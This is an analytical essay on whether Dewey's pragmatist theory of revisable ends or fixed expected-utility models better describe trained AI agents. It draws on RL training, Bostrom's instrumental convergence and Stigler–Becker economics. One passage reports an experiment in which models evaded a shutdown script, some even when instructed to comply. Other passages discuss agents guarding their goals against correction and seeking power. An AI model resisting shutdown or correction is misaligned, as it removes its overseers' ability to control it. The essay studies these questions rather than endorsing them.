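# Pragmatist theories of action as a model of AI agents

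## Background: trained agents and two accounts of their goals

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them, and continues to act based on what happens. Programs that play chess, drive cars or repair software are agents in this sense, but a program that labels photographs is not. Most agents of current interest are trained. Instead of developers writing rules for the agent's behaviour, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts a neural network until it does things that the developers score highly. The developers can say exactly what they scored, but it is much less clear what goals, if any, the finished system has.

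AI theorists have mostly borrowed their account of an agent's goals from economics and decision theory. They give the agent a utility function, which ranks outcomes by assigning each a number. The function stays the same while the agent acts, and the agent tries to maximize it. Philosophers in the pragmatist tradition, above all the American John Dewey (1859–1952), held instead that people's ends take shape as they act, and that people revise those ends as they find out what pursuing them involves. Either account might fit trained agents, neither might, or each might fit some agents in some circumstances.

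### Training by reward

A network learning to play a board game takes a description of the position as input and outputs a probability for each legal move. Its weights are adjustable numbers that determine which outputs follow which inputs. The mapping from what an agent observes to what it does is called its policy, usually written π. The weights start out random, so the moves do too. The network plays a game, often against a copy of itself, and the training program assigns the result a number called the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A learning algorithm then changes the weights so that moves from games that went better than average become more probable and moves from games that went worse become less probable. After a great many games, the network plays well.

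One of the earliest such algorithms, REINFORCE, fits on a line. In the form that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give it, the change in the weights after an action *a* in a state *s* is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward, and the last factor is the direction of change in the weights that makes *a* more probable. Suppose a network has a single weight, the log-odds of move A, and picks A or B with probability 0.5 each. Move A wins and earns a reward of 1, move B loses and earns 0, and the baseline is 0.5. If the network plays A, the reward is 0.5 above the baseline, and an update with step size 1 raises the probability of A from 0.50 to about 0.56. If it plays B, the reward is 0.5 below the baseline, so the update makes B less probable and again raises the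 probability of A to about 0.56.

The reward appears only in the training program's arithmetic. The network in this example never receives it as an input, and after training it plays without any reward. The reward explains why training produced this policy, but the formula does not show whether the policy also contains anything like a wish for reward or for winning. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write that the agent's goal is to find the best action in each state. This is standard textbook usage, but it describes the purpose of the training procedure.

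Systems that people use are more elaborate. AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go, also learned to estimate how good a position was. Chai and Railton (2025) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that it learned by playing against itself, and that its developers found it improved as they removed human input. The developers still decided what counted as a win.

### From language model to agent

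Developers first train a language model on a different task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In this stage, called pretraining, they feed a network text that often runs to trillions of tokens and adjust the weights to raise the probability that the network gives to each token based on the tokens before it. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet much use for anything else. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers.

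Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. In its older form, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model writes one response to one prompt, a score arrives, often from a second model that predicts human preferences, and the episode is over. What they call agentic reinforcement learning runs over many steps. Some of the model's outputs are plain text and others are actions, such as a search query or a command, and the reward comes for completing the task, perhaps with smaller rewards for progress along the way. Passing a set of software tests is a typical criterion. Training pushes up the expected sum of these rewards,

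J = E( Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) )

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

To run the model as an agent, developers wrap it in ordinary code that van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's output and carries out any tool calls in it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to get a failing test to pass. The harness sends the request to the model, which writes some reasoning and a command to open a file. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the prompt. The model then writes more reasoning and proposes an edit. This loop of reasoning, action and observation continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness stops the loop. The model's weights usually don't change during the loop. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything from earlier steps that affects step forty must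 be in the prompt at that point.

### Expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to each outcome. The numbers rank the outcomes and also say by how much the agent prefers one to another. (Doubling them all, or adding ten to each, makes no difference to any choice.) When an action might lead to several outcomes, its expected utility is the sum of their utilities, each weighted by its probability:

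EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

On the expected-utility model, an agent picks the action for which this sum is highest, and U does not change.

Suppose the coding agent must choose between patching a faulty module and rewriting it. A working patch has a utility of 6, a working rewrite 10, and a failure 0. The agent estimates that the patch will work with probability 0.9 and the rewrite with probability 0.6. The patch then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and the rewrite 0.6 × 10 = 6.0, so the agent starts rewriting. It opens the file, finds the code more tangled than it expected, and lowers its estimate for the rewrite to 0.5. The rewrite's expected utility falls to 5.0, so the agent switches to the patch. It has changed its plan without changing its utility function. The model allows the agent to learn any amount about means, so a change of course is not in itself evidence against the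 model.

The training objective J has the same form as expected utility, with reward in place of utility. But J measures only the expected reward from a policy's behavior, and a policy can score well either because it computes something like expected utility or because it has a large stock of well-trained responses and computes nothing of the kind. The shared form therefore does not imply that training installs the reward function inside the agent as its utility function.

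Researchers still have theoretical reasons to prefer the expected-utility model. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) write that the usual practice of giving a possible agent a utility or reward function comes from coherence theorems. These theorems show that preferences obeying certain axioms are equivalent to expected-utility maximisation. A related argument holds that an agent that breaks the axioms is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent would accept one by one but that is certain to leave it worse off.

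### The pragmatist alternative

In a variation on the rewrite example, the agent discovers halfway through that other programs depend on the module's odd behaviour, and it comes to treat that behaviour as something to preserve and document, which was not part of its original aim. Here the end itself seems to have changed. Dewey calls this sort of end an end-in-view, a foreseen consequence that guides present activity and stays open to revision. On his account, much conduct needs no end-in-view and runs on habit, an acquired disposition to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. A change of end counts as a revision if the agent made it because of something it learned about the means or consequences of pursuing that end. Otherwise it is drift. An agent that lost track of its instructions after six hours has drifted, and its case does not support Dewey's account. A defender of the fixed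 utility function will say that even the agent in the example wanted well-behaved software all along and merely found out what that required. How many cases this reply can cover is a serious question that needs a separate argument.

Some recent writers on AI come close to the pragmatist picture. Chai and Railton observe that humans for now specify most of the goals of AI agents and leave the agents to form subgoals and plans. They think the idea of agency does not require this, since humans and other animals also modify their end goals. They also hold that "agency is a form of inquiry", because every action tests an expectation that may turn out wrong. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent as having goals that always depend on its history, its possible actions and its environment. The goals it forms and the actions it takes in turn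 change all three. They concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents, and suggested adding stored memories and tools. Their conclusion needs to be reassessed because developers now routinely add both.

### Where an end could change

To say that a language-model agent "changed its goal" is ambiguous, because what steers such an agent sits in more than one place.

Training changes a model's weights, which affects every later use of the model. A learning algorithm outside the agent makes the change. For Dewey, an agent revises its own ends when it finds something out, so a weight update fits his account rather badly and looks more like forming a habit.

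Within a single task, an agent's end could change through its context, the text the model is working from (its instructions, its reasoning so far and the results of its tool calls). A model with frozen weights may act quite differently after reading a surprising file, but the change disappears with the context when the task is over. A fixed policy therefore does not imply a fixed end. The policy maps everything the agent has observed so far to an action, so an agent can pursue one end early in a task and another later under the same policy.

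An agent's ends could change across tasks through stored memory, which the harness saves and loads into later prompts. Van Duijn and colleagues describe several designs, including MemoryBank, which keeps layered summaries of past exchanges and an updated profile of the user. In principle, a stored note about what to aim for could direct an agent for months without any change to its weights.

The borders between these places are not sharp. Some developers fine-tune a model on new experience and treat the weights as a kind of memory. When a long task outgrows the context window, the harness compresses the earlier text. If the summary leaves out a constraint, the agent may drift, which means it starts to pursue something different although it has learned nothing. Still, the location affects what a finding can show. An agent that revises its ends in context but starts every task from the same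 instructions might look like Dewey's agent over an afternoon but like a fixed-goal agent over a year.

### Why the choice of model matters

Much of the concern about advanced AI comes from predictions that are supposed to hold whatever an agent's goals are. The best-known form of the argument, in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it if the agent still exists, which gives it a reason to preserve itself. It has a similar reason to acquire resources. Stephen Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that needs computing power to run and could use money for chess books and tutors, and so develops subgoals of acquiring more of both.

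Bostrom's prediction of goal-content integrity bears most directly on the present question. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering the goal, including developers who try to correct it. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that rewrites a final goal to make its promises credible to others, or because storing part of its utility function takes more resources than that part is worth. He limits the argument to final goals, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

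The two accounts disagree about that parenthesis. If trained agents have a layer of final goals that learning never reaches, the argument applies to that layer, but if all their ends are open to revision, it is hard to see what they would be guarding. The other predictions depend less on which account is right. An agent that expected its ends to change would still have some reason to keep money and computing power for whatever it came to want, so a pragmatist account could allow for resource-seeking even without goal-guarding.

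A fixed goal is not enough to support the alarming predictions either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that even if power might help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it. Thorstad notes that many arguments for that further conclusion assume that AI agents are well modelled as optimising goals, often as expected-utility maximisers. Thorstad grants the assumption and objects instead that agents have several goals at once. Money would help most people get most of what they want, but few of them rob banks, because they also care about other people and about the law. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the point to agents that might resist being switched off. Even a perfect maximiser need not resist if respect for human preferences is among the things it maximises. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial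 agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts how much it predicts, because without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. Tarsney adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Describing agents and designing them

The question here is which account better describes and predicts how trained agents behave. The expected-utility model could be right about how a rational agent ought to choose and still be a poor guide to a given network. Nor can we learn about the agents developers have built from a view about whether they ought to build agents with revisable ends. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning because he wants to work out what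 systems would do, whether or not their conduct counts as rational. Thorstad's shutdown paper likewise separates work that uses resistance to shutdown as a reason to expect catastrophe from work on building agents that do not resist.

More than one description of an agent's goals will usually fit the same behaviour. Xu and Rivera accept this and count a policy as goal-directed to the extent that it is well described as near-optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward only some states or moves. Their basic measure compares the probability of getting the policy by drawing a reward function at random and solving for a near-optimal policy with the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. In one test, they generated 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them for the best policy, gave the other half random policies,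 and trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that led straight back to the state it was already in. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less. But every reward function in the comparison stays the same while the policy runs, so the method has no separate category for a policy whose goals change, and a low score could mean either that an agent has no goals or that its goals change.

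An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses at length, raises the same difficulty with real language models. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A believer in fixed utility functions can say that GPT-5 cared all along about doing what the user wanted and learned from the new instruction what that was. A pragmatist can say that finishing the problems was an end that GPT-5 formed during the task and gave up when the instructions changed. The percentages are consistent with both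 accounts, so choosing between them would require knowing whether the instruction changed how the model ranked the outcomes or only its understanding of what the user was asking for.

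## How Dewey and other pragmatists explain action

Dewey doubted that a change in what an agent wants is always separate from an improvement in how it understands its situation. The question of which has occurred can arise, for example, when an agent reads a new instruction and changes course. He first gave his reasons in a paper on reflexes, about 25 years before the book that contains most of his theory of ends.

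### The child and the candle

Psychologists in the 1890s often explained behaviour by the reflex arc, in which a sensation comes in, the brain processes it, and a movement goes out. *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (Dewey, 1896) takes up William James's stock example of a child who sees a candle. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus and grasping at it is the response. The burn is a second stimulus, and pulling the hand back is a second response.

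Dewey accepted this as a rough description but complained that it divides one activity into pieces and then has to explain how they fit together. The activity starts with the child looking, not with a sensation of light. Looking involves moving the head and eyes, and those movements partly determine what the child sees. When the child reaches, sight guides the arm, and the reaching keeps the eyes on the candle. If the eyes wander, the arm takes up some other task. Dewey called the whole activity a coordination and treated stimulus and response as phases of it. The burn completes the same coordination, which is why the child can learn from it. Pain unconnected with the looking would teach the child nothing about candles. Afterwards the child sees the light as something that hurts on contact.

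The child's action changes the next stimulus, so the process runs in a circuit rather than along an arc. How a person experiences a stimulus also depends on what they were already doing. A loud noise is a different experience for someone reading a book than for someone keeping watch alone in the dark.

Action often needs no thought. When someone walks, the feel of the floor prompts the next step, and the sight of corn prompts a hen to peck. Dewey added the example of the self-binding reaper, a harvesting machine that cut grain and tied it in bundles. An observer can describe all these movements as fitted to an end, though in a footnote Dewey declined to say how far the end is real. A harder case is a child who has reached for bright lights before and has sometimes had fun, sometimes found food and sometimes burnt a hand. This child hesitates. The child has to work out what sort of light this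 is and whether to reach for it, which Dewey held to be the same problem. The half-begun reach makes the child look harder, and what the child then sees settles whether to go on.

Dewey also thought that psychologists made a mistake about such cases, which he called the psychological or historical fallacy. They took a feature of a finished result and read it back into the process that produced it. Someone who watches the experienced child avoid a flame, for example, may suppose that the stimulus "dangerous light" was there from the beginning, although the child had to make it out. An observer who knows where an agent finished can easily make the same mistake about ends, by assuming that the agent aimed there throughout.

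In the candle example, the child already disliked pain before encountering a flame, so a believer in fixed preferences can say that only the child's beliefs changed. The example therefore does not settle anything about utility functions. Dewey needed a further argument that ends also form through experience, which he developed in his later books.

### Impulse, habit and deliberation

Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, treats habit as the key to social psychology and individual thinking as secondary to it, but in an infant, impulse comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a hungry newborn, which cries without any notion that crying will bring food, and is fed. Later the child gets the idea that crying brings relief and cries for that reason, acting for the first time with an end in view. If the adults had responded differently,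 the same impulse might have acquired a different end. This is one reason Dewey started from impulse rather than desire, which is already for something in particular. He also denied that people stay at rest until some lack moves them; children are in motion all day, often for no purpose.

A habit channels impulse into a particular way of acting. The habits that mattered most to Dewey were customs, which children pick up from the people around them. For example, a society may forbid a food because a disaster once followed a meal of it, and people may still recoil from that food long after everyone has forgotten why. Habits free people's attention for other things. But a habit preserves a way of acting without preserving its original purpose, so it can have quite unwanted results when the surroundings change. People cannot stop a habit by willpower alone, because they have to find out what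 would change it.

People start to deliberate when something blocks a habit or impulse. The usual means may be missing, an old way of doing things may have begun to cause trouble, or two habits may conflict. Dewey described what follows as "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination)" of the possible courses of action. The person imagines acting on each blocked tendency in turn, pictures the situations that would result, and reacts to them now with pleasure or annoyance. These reactions strengthen some tendencies, restrain others, and sometimes stir up a habit that wasn't involved before. Because the acts are only imagined, the person can reject one without having to undo anything. Deliberation stops when the person finds a course that meets no serious obstacle, and settling on that course is the choice.

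On the expected-utility model, a ranking of outcomes exists before the choice and explains it. Dewey agreed that people have preferences beforehand, but he thought they have too many and that these conflict. Deliberation turns them into one preference that can guide action, and this may differ from all the originals because each tendency changes to fit with the others. Sometimes one object so dominates a person's imagination that it crowds out the rest, and the person acts without having chosen reasonably. People can bring this on themselves. Dewey's example is Oliver Cromwell, who worked himself into a rage when something he wanted to do went against his conscience. Dewey called deliberation rational to the degree that it remakes old aims and habits, and irrational to the degree that a fixed end limits which consequences a person foresees.

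### Archers and sailors

Dewey thought that ends-in-view begin as results that people produce by accident. People first shoot and throw on instinct. When they notice a result they like, they start to shoot with it in mind. Because they already shoot, they then set up targets, which make the shooting more effective and more interesting. Dewey concluded that "in a strict sense an end-in-view is a means in present action", since the thought of the target helps archers organise what they are doing now.

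When a ship's crew reaches harbour, their arrival begins a new activity as much as it finishes the voyage. For Dewey, the sailor's thought of the harbour marks the point at which the activity will need a new direction. This is obvious in the case of sailors, but Dewey complained that philosophers forget it when they write about ends in general.

For Dewey, a wish becomes an end-in-view, or aim, only when someone learns about the means of achieving it. People who watched birds must often have wished to fly, but he counted the wish as a fancy until someone studied how a bird, though heavier than air, stays up. Many people had likewise dreamed of light without oil or friction before Edison investigated how such light occurs and assembled the means to produce it. On this account, every advance in science makes new aims possible. These examples don't yet show people revising what they want, however,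 since an inventor who learns how to make a lamp may want exactly what they wanted before.

### What a fixed end hides

Dewey also objected on practical grounds to treating an end as complete in itself. Any act has many effects, and someone who picks out one of them as *the* end stops looking at the others. In an example from *Human Nature and Conduct*, a lie would save a man's soul. It would still have the usual effects of lying, including damage to trust, even though the liar was aiming at salvation. Dewey accused statesmen of this error when they hold that their country's welfare justifies any measure. He accused business executives of it too, and thought everyone makes it when they want one thing badly enough.

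Dewey suspected that people half know what they are doing, and that they avoid a full survey of consequences because it would make them uneasy. He was equally critical of moralists who judge only by motives, because they treat the feeling of meaning well as the one consequence that counts. Fixed ends also make people careless about present conditions. An aim formed without studying the available means gives little guidance when difficulties arise, so the person falls back on what they usually do.

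This argument conflates two properties, though an end can have one without the other. An end is isolated if it covers only one or a few of an action's effects, and it is fixed if learning never changes it. Dewey's examples are mostly of isolation. A utility function over complete outcomes could give weight to the saved soul, the damaged trust and every other effect its owner could foresee, and still never change. It would then be fixed but not isolated. Dewey might answer that nobody can settle in advance how much every possible effect matters, so a fixed end will in practice leave some effects out. This is probably his best reply, but it depends on the limits of foresight, and it is advice about which ends to hold rather than evidence about which ends a given agent has.

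### Imagined consequences and calculated pleasures

Dewey opposed the utilitarian theory that people deliberate by adding up the pleasures and pains that each course of action would bring. *Human Nature and Conduct* compares a person deliberating to an actor in a play, and the utilitarian picture of that person to a clerk with a ledger. A miser goes after gold and a doctor sets about healing because habit and occupation already move them, not because they have added up the pleasures and pains. When people think about absent things, they respond to them much as they would if those things were present. Pleasure and pain enter deliberation as present reactions to what a person imagines.

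Dewey had several objections to the ledger theory. People who deliberate mostly think about situations, and dwell on how they themselves will feel only in moments of self-pity or self-glorification. The sum is also impossible to work out, because how much someone will enjoy a thing depends on their condition and circumstances when it arrives, and both may change for reasons unconnected with the choice. For example, someone may look forward to a meal while hungry but be full when it arrives. His sharpest objection was that if sympathetic people count others' pain as a loss to themselves, they might as well become callous, or even cruel, so that the loss disappears or turns into a gain.

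Modern expected-utility theory avoids most of Dewey's objections. A utility function can rank situations directly instead of measuring pleasure, and probabilities account for uncertain circumstances. An agent that uses its present utility function to decide whether to become callous will normally decide against it, for the same reason that Bostrom predicts agents will protect their goals. Dewey's case still raises the question of where the weights come from.

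Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs and cares about pay and free time. Job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for time, and job B scores 5 and 7. With weights of 0.6 on pay and 0.4 on time, A scores 6.0 overall and B scores 5.8. With equal weights, A scores 5.5 and B scores 6.0. On the expected-utility model, the person already has the weights and applies them. On Dewey's account, imagining an ordinary week in each job may settle the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this point with a man buying a suit for job interviews. Both processes could lead to the same choice, so an observer who sees only the choice cannot tell which one produced it.

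### Appraising what one values

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey distinguished prizing from appraising. To prize something is to go after it or hold on to it, and by this time he doubted that an account of valuing needed to mention inner feelings. To appraise something is to ask whether it is worth prizing, given what it takes to get it and what it leads to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who eats ice cream without thinking about it. She gets stomach aches, looks into the cause, and discovers that she is lactose-intolerant. She imagines what it would be like to give up ice cream, take pills, or buy a lactose-free kind. She decides on the lactose-free kind because it tastes just as good and the pills would be a bother. Her decision changes what she wants, not just how she gets it, and she can say why. It is also a prediction that she will be content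 with the results. If she isn't, she has evidence against her judgment and must think again, perhaps even about what the problem was, as a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis after a treatment fails.

This is a better example of revision than the electric lamp, because learning about the consequences changed her goal. It is still not a pure example, since she presumably liked sweet things and disliked stomach aches all along, and someone who thinks in terms of utility functions will say that these two preferences fully explain the change.

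Dewey's own book uses a story from Charles Lamb's comic essay on roast pig. A house burns down with pigs inside, the owners discover that they like the taste, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want roast pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if ends had their value apart from means. He was right, but an expected-utility maximiser with fixed ends would also count the loss of the house, so the story is an argument against valuing ends in isolation from means, not against having fixed ends.

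### Joas and Whitford

Hans Joas, a German sociologist, later extended the argument in *The Creativity of Action* (1992). He argued that theories of rational action tacitly assume an actor who can pursue clear purposes, controls their own body and is independent of other people. When one of these assumptions fails, the theorist can only record a lapse from rationality. Joas thought all three needed explaining. People's goals are often vague until a situation calls for something definite, so the situation helps to form the goal. People cannot always control their bodies at will, for example when they try hard to fall asleep. They become able to act as individuals only through dealings with others.

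Josh Whitford's *Pragmatism and the untenable dualism of means and ends* (2002) criticizes rational choice theory, which explains conduct as the choice of the best available means to ends that people already have. Whitford objects that the theory assumes people carry a portfolio of beliefs and desires from one situation to the next. If people form and change their ends while they look for means, a theory that takes the ends as given leaves part of their conduct unexplained. This matters more over longer periods. An economist may lose nothing by treating tastes as given when explaining this morning's purchases, but the same assumption is much riskier when explaining purchases over ten years.

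### Does appraisal need a final end?

The standard objection to Dewey is that appraisal has to stop somewhere. If a thing's value lies in its consequences, and their value lies in further consequences, the regress continues unless some final end is valuable in itself. That end may be whatever the person happens to desire, in which case Dewey's view is only the familiar one that desire supplies ends and reason finds the means to them.

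Dewey argued that people work out what an end amounts to by considering how to reach it and what reaching it would bring, rather than settling on a complete end first and then looking for means. A walker who comes to a ditch, for example, may decide that the lake beyond is not worth the crossing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey admitted that any particular judgment depends on something the person simply values. But the person may appraise that value on another occasion.

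Dewey can reply to the regress argument by granting that a person takes some valuing for granted at every moment. This does not imply that the person always takes the same valuing for granted, just as everyone's having a mother does not imply that everyone has the same mother. So the regress argument neither establishes a permanent final end nor rules one out. Whether a particular agent has one is a question of fact.

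Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, argues that Dewey struggled with final ends for most of his career and that strong prejudices kept him from resolving the problem satisfactorily. Richardson also points out a gap in the argument from context. Even if people always form their ends-in-view in particular situations, each end might be a local version of some essential human good. A person who wants to repair a friendship today and visit an aunt tomorrow could be pursuing companionship in both cases, so ends-in-view can change while the underlying good stays the same.

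Richardson's remedy is to restore final ends and make them subject to deliberation. Garver illustrates this with two examples in a review of Richardson's 1994 book, *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*. Someone who wants to be a doctor learns what the training and the job involve, and finds that law school looks better. Someone else wants national security at first and comes to value courageous action for its own sake. The first person drops an end and the second makes one more specific, both while deciding what to do.

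Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, claimed that rational choice between ends needs a common measure. Richardson answers that Sidgwick confused how general a judgment is with how much authority it has. Some of our firmest convictions are about particular matters, and they can correct a general principle or be corrected by one. The person deliberating decides where deliberation stops, since no ultimate principle fixes the place. For Richardson, a final end orients and regulates what people do, but it need not be a quantity they maximise.

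If this is right, finding that a trained agent has a lasting, overarching concern would not show that it fits the expected-utility model. One would also need to know whether the agent maximises anything and whether learning could change the concern.

Garver also points out that people have practical reasons for rejecting or defending ultimate ends. Dewey rejected them partly because he thought that belief in them encourages fanaticism, which is a reason to wish that people had none. Defenders may prefer to protect an end by keeping it out of discussion altogether, because if it rests on an argument, a better argument may overturn it.

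### Trained models in Dewey's terms

Dewey was writing about human beings, so applying his terms to trained models takes some guesswork. Habit is the easiest term to apply. A trained policy fits his definition well, and like a custom, it can outlast the conditions that made it useful. *Human Nature and Conduct* also stresses that habits need an environment, as walking needs the ground as well as legs. A coding agent's habit of running the tests after each edit needs a harness that carries out the command and returns the result, so someone who examined only the weights would miss part of the habit.

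Dewey attributed the persistence of war to the inertia of established habit, whereas conservatives of his day saw it as proof that human nature could not be changed. Similarly, an AI agent that keeps doing something after it stops serving a purpose may have a fixed goal or just a strong habit. The comparison is weaker over longer periods, because people's habits change with use while a deployed model's weights usually stay the same.

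Impulse is harder to find in AI agents. The random moves of an untrained game-playing network are a plausible example, since they have no purpose and training can shape them in many directions. But a baby notices that crying brings food and then cries for that reason, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts the network from outside, and the network may never represent the connection between its moves and their results. A child starts with impulses and then acquires the customs of one community, while a language model learns the written customs of millions of people during pretraining, before it has taken any action of its own.

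Dewey also imagined a darker version of the archer example, in which generations of people had bows thrust into their hands and had to keep shooting at targets they had no part in making. He thought they would come to believe that targets exist to force people to be active. A network in training is in much the same position, since developers choose its targets and the algorithm keeps it working towards them. It might still form ends-in-view of its own within a task. If a coding agent writes "first find out why the parser fails" and that sentence guides its later steps, the sentence does what Dewey thought an end-in-view does. An error message can block a habitual move, and the reasoning that a model writes before it tries something else resembles the rehearsal Dewey described.

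The parallel between people and AI agents fails most clearly over needs. The child learns from the candle because burns hurt, and the woman gives up ordinary ice cream because it makes her ill. When a coding agent deletes the wrong file, the harness returns some text, but the agent's own condition gets no worse, and it has no bodily needs such as hunger. The model may still treat the text as bad news, because human writing and later training have disposed it to. That could count as prizing in *Theory of Valuation*, which treats prizing as a matter of what one moves towards and away from, but it falls well short of the standard of Joas, who put the living body at the centre of action.

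This difference could affect behaviour in two ways. Pain and discomfort draw people's attention to side effects they were not looking for, so a model that feels neither may revise its ends only where training has taught it to notice that something is wrong. Needs also keep human ends stable, because people still have to eat and sleep, and still want company, however often they change their plans. A model has only its weights and instructions to keep its ends stable, so its ends might drift further than a person's would once a long task has pushed those instructions out of view.

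## Whether a revised end can be rewritten as a fixed utility function

When an agent seems to have changed its end, a defender of the expected-utility model can reply that the agent only learned more about how to satisfy a utility function that never changed. This redescription works well for one of the pragmatists' standard examples and less clearly for another. Its main weakness is that, without limits on the utility function, it works for any possible example.

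### A walker at a ditch

In the full version of the ditch example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the walker finds only one log long enough to reach the other side. It is narrow at one end and her balance is bad, so she gives up on reaching the lake.

Suppose that reaching the lake is worth 10 to her, going home is worth 4 and a fall is worth −30, and that she puts the chance of a fall at 0.3. Crossing then has an expected utility of

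0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2

Going home is worth 4, so she turns back. She could have given the same three values at breakfast. She has only learned that the way to the lake carries a 0.3 chance of a fall, which is a belief about means. With these values, crossing and going home are equally good when the chance of a fall is 0.15. If she finds a wider log that cuts the chance to 0.05, crossing is worth 8 and she should carry on. If she still goes home, the risk can't fully explain her choice.

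In *Reconstructing Rationality*, a thesis on Dewey and town planning, Dorstewitz (2008) calls this kind of adjustment "strategic compromise" and accepts that a model with fixed ends can account for it. The same goes for a variation in which the walker sees a hungry-looking bear on the far side of the ditch. Like the story of the roast pigs, the ditch example is an objection to considering ends in isolation rather than to treating them as fixed.

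### A suit for job interviews

The suit is a harder case. A man needs a suit for interviews that he hopes will lead to a much better-paid job. Suppose his usual weights are 0.5 on durability, 0.4 on cheapness and 0.1 on style. A plain suit scores 9, 9 and 3 on these qualities, and a stylish one scores 5, 3 and 9.

| Weights on durability, cheapness and style | Plain suit | Stylish suit |
|---|---|---|
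| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 4.8 | 7.4 |

If thinking about the interviews moves the man from the first set of weights to the second, his choice reverses. Dewey argued that if the man were just adding up priorities he already had, deliberation would hardly be necessary. This argument is weak, because a man with fixed weights may still have to work hard to find out how long the cloth will last or what interviewers notice.

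The job alone might explain the reversal. We can keep the old weights and add the job as a separate outcome worth 20. If the plain suit gives him a 0.3 chance of getting the job and the stylish suit a 0.5 chance, the plain suit is worth 8.4 + 6 = 14.4 and the stylish one 4.6 + 10 = 14.6. So he buys the stylish suit, though he cares no more about style than before. Similarly, if he expects to wear the suit only once, he can ignore durability this time without caring any less about durable clothes in general.

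One way to test whether he has come to value style itself is to move the interviews to the telephone, where a stylish suit can't help him get the job. With his old weights, he would go back to the plain suit. If he still pays extra for the stylish one, his weights do seem to have changed.

Even then, he may have discovered a taste rather than acquired one. The economics paper *Preference Discovery* considers whether people don't know their tastes until they have tried things. On that view, wearing a good suit showed the man a taste he already had. A single purchase can't rule this out, but a long series might. The choices of someone discovering a fixed taste should become stable after enough experience, whereas someone whose weights come from deliberation may keep changing them as new problems arise.

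### Stable tastes and changing circumstances

The most ambitious attempt to explain behaviour without appealing to changes in taste is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes, skills and information. Their main device is to assume that people combine goods with time and skill to produce what they want, and to define the utility function over these products rather than the goods themselves.

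The economist Alfred Marshall had remarked that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker answered that listening builds skill. If an hour of listening yields two units of appreciation for a beginner and four for an experienced listener, each unit takes the experienced listener half as much time, so that person consumes more appreciation with the same tastes. Using heroin, by contrast, reduces the user's later capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only slightly as a result, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

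They also suggested that people want fashionable things for social distinction. The man who still buys stylish suits after the interviews may therefore be dressing for his new colleagues, so a proper test would have to remove the audience as well as the job.

Even habit can be economical on this view. Suppose a shopper keeps going back to one shop because comparing prices takes effort. If a search costs C, the price found is p, and the price paid creeps up at a rate δ with each purchase after the search, the best number of purchases between searches is approximately

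r = √(2C / δp)

With C = 9, p = 50 and δ = 0.01, the shopper should search once every six purchases. If a new website cuts C, the cost of searching, to 1, the shopper should search once every two purchases. A shopper whose habit saves effort will then search more often, but one who is just unwilling to change will not.

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof". They wanted economists to judge it by its results, and they derived predictions from it. A tax should reduce the use of beneficially addictive goods, such as music, more than that of harmfully addictive ones. A permanent change in the environment should affect the young more than the old, because the young have more years in which to profit from new skills. They called appeals to unstable tastes "a convenient crutch". The warning is fair, but inventing a new commodity, such as euphoria, can be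 a crutch too. Heroin acts directly on the brain, so it may well change what people want.

A similar explanation might apply to trained agents. A coding agent that writes a quick test script early in a task may run tests more often afterward because testing now takes less effort. An observer who only counted the tests might conclude that the agent had come to value testing. If someone deletes the script and the agent goes back to testing rarely, the easier means of testing is the better explanation.

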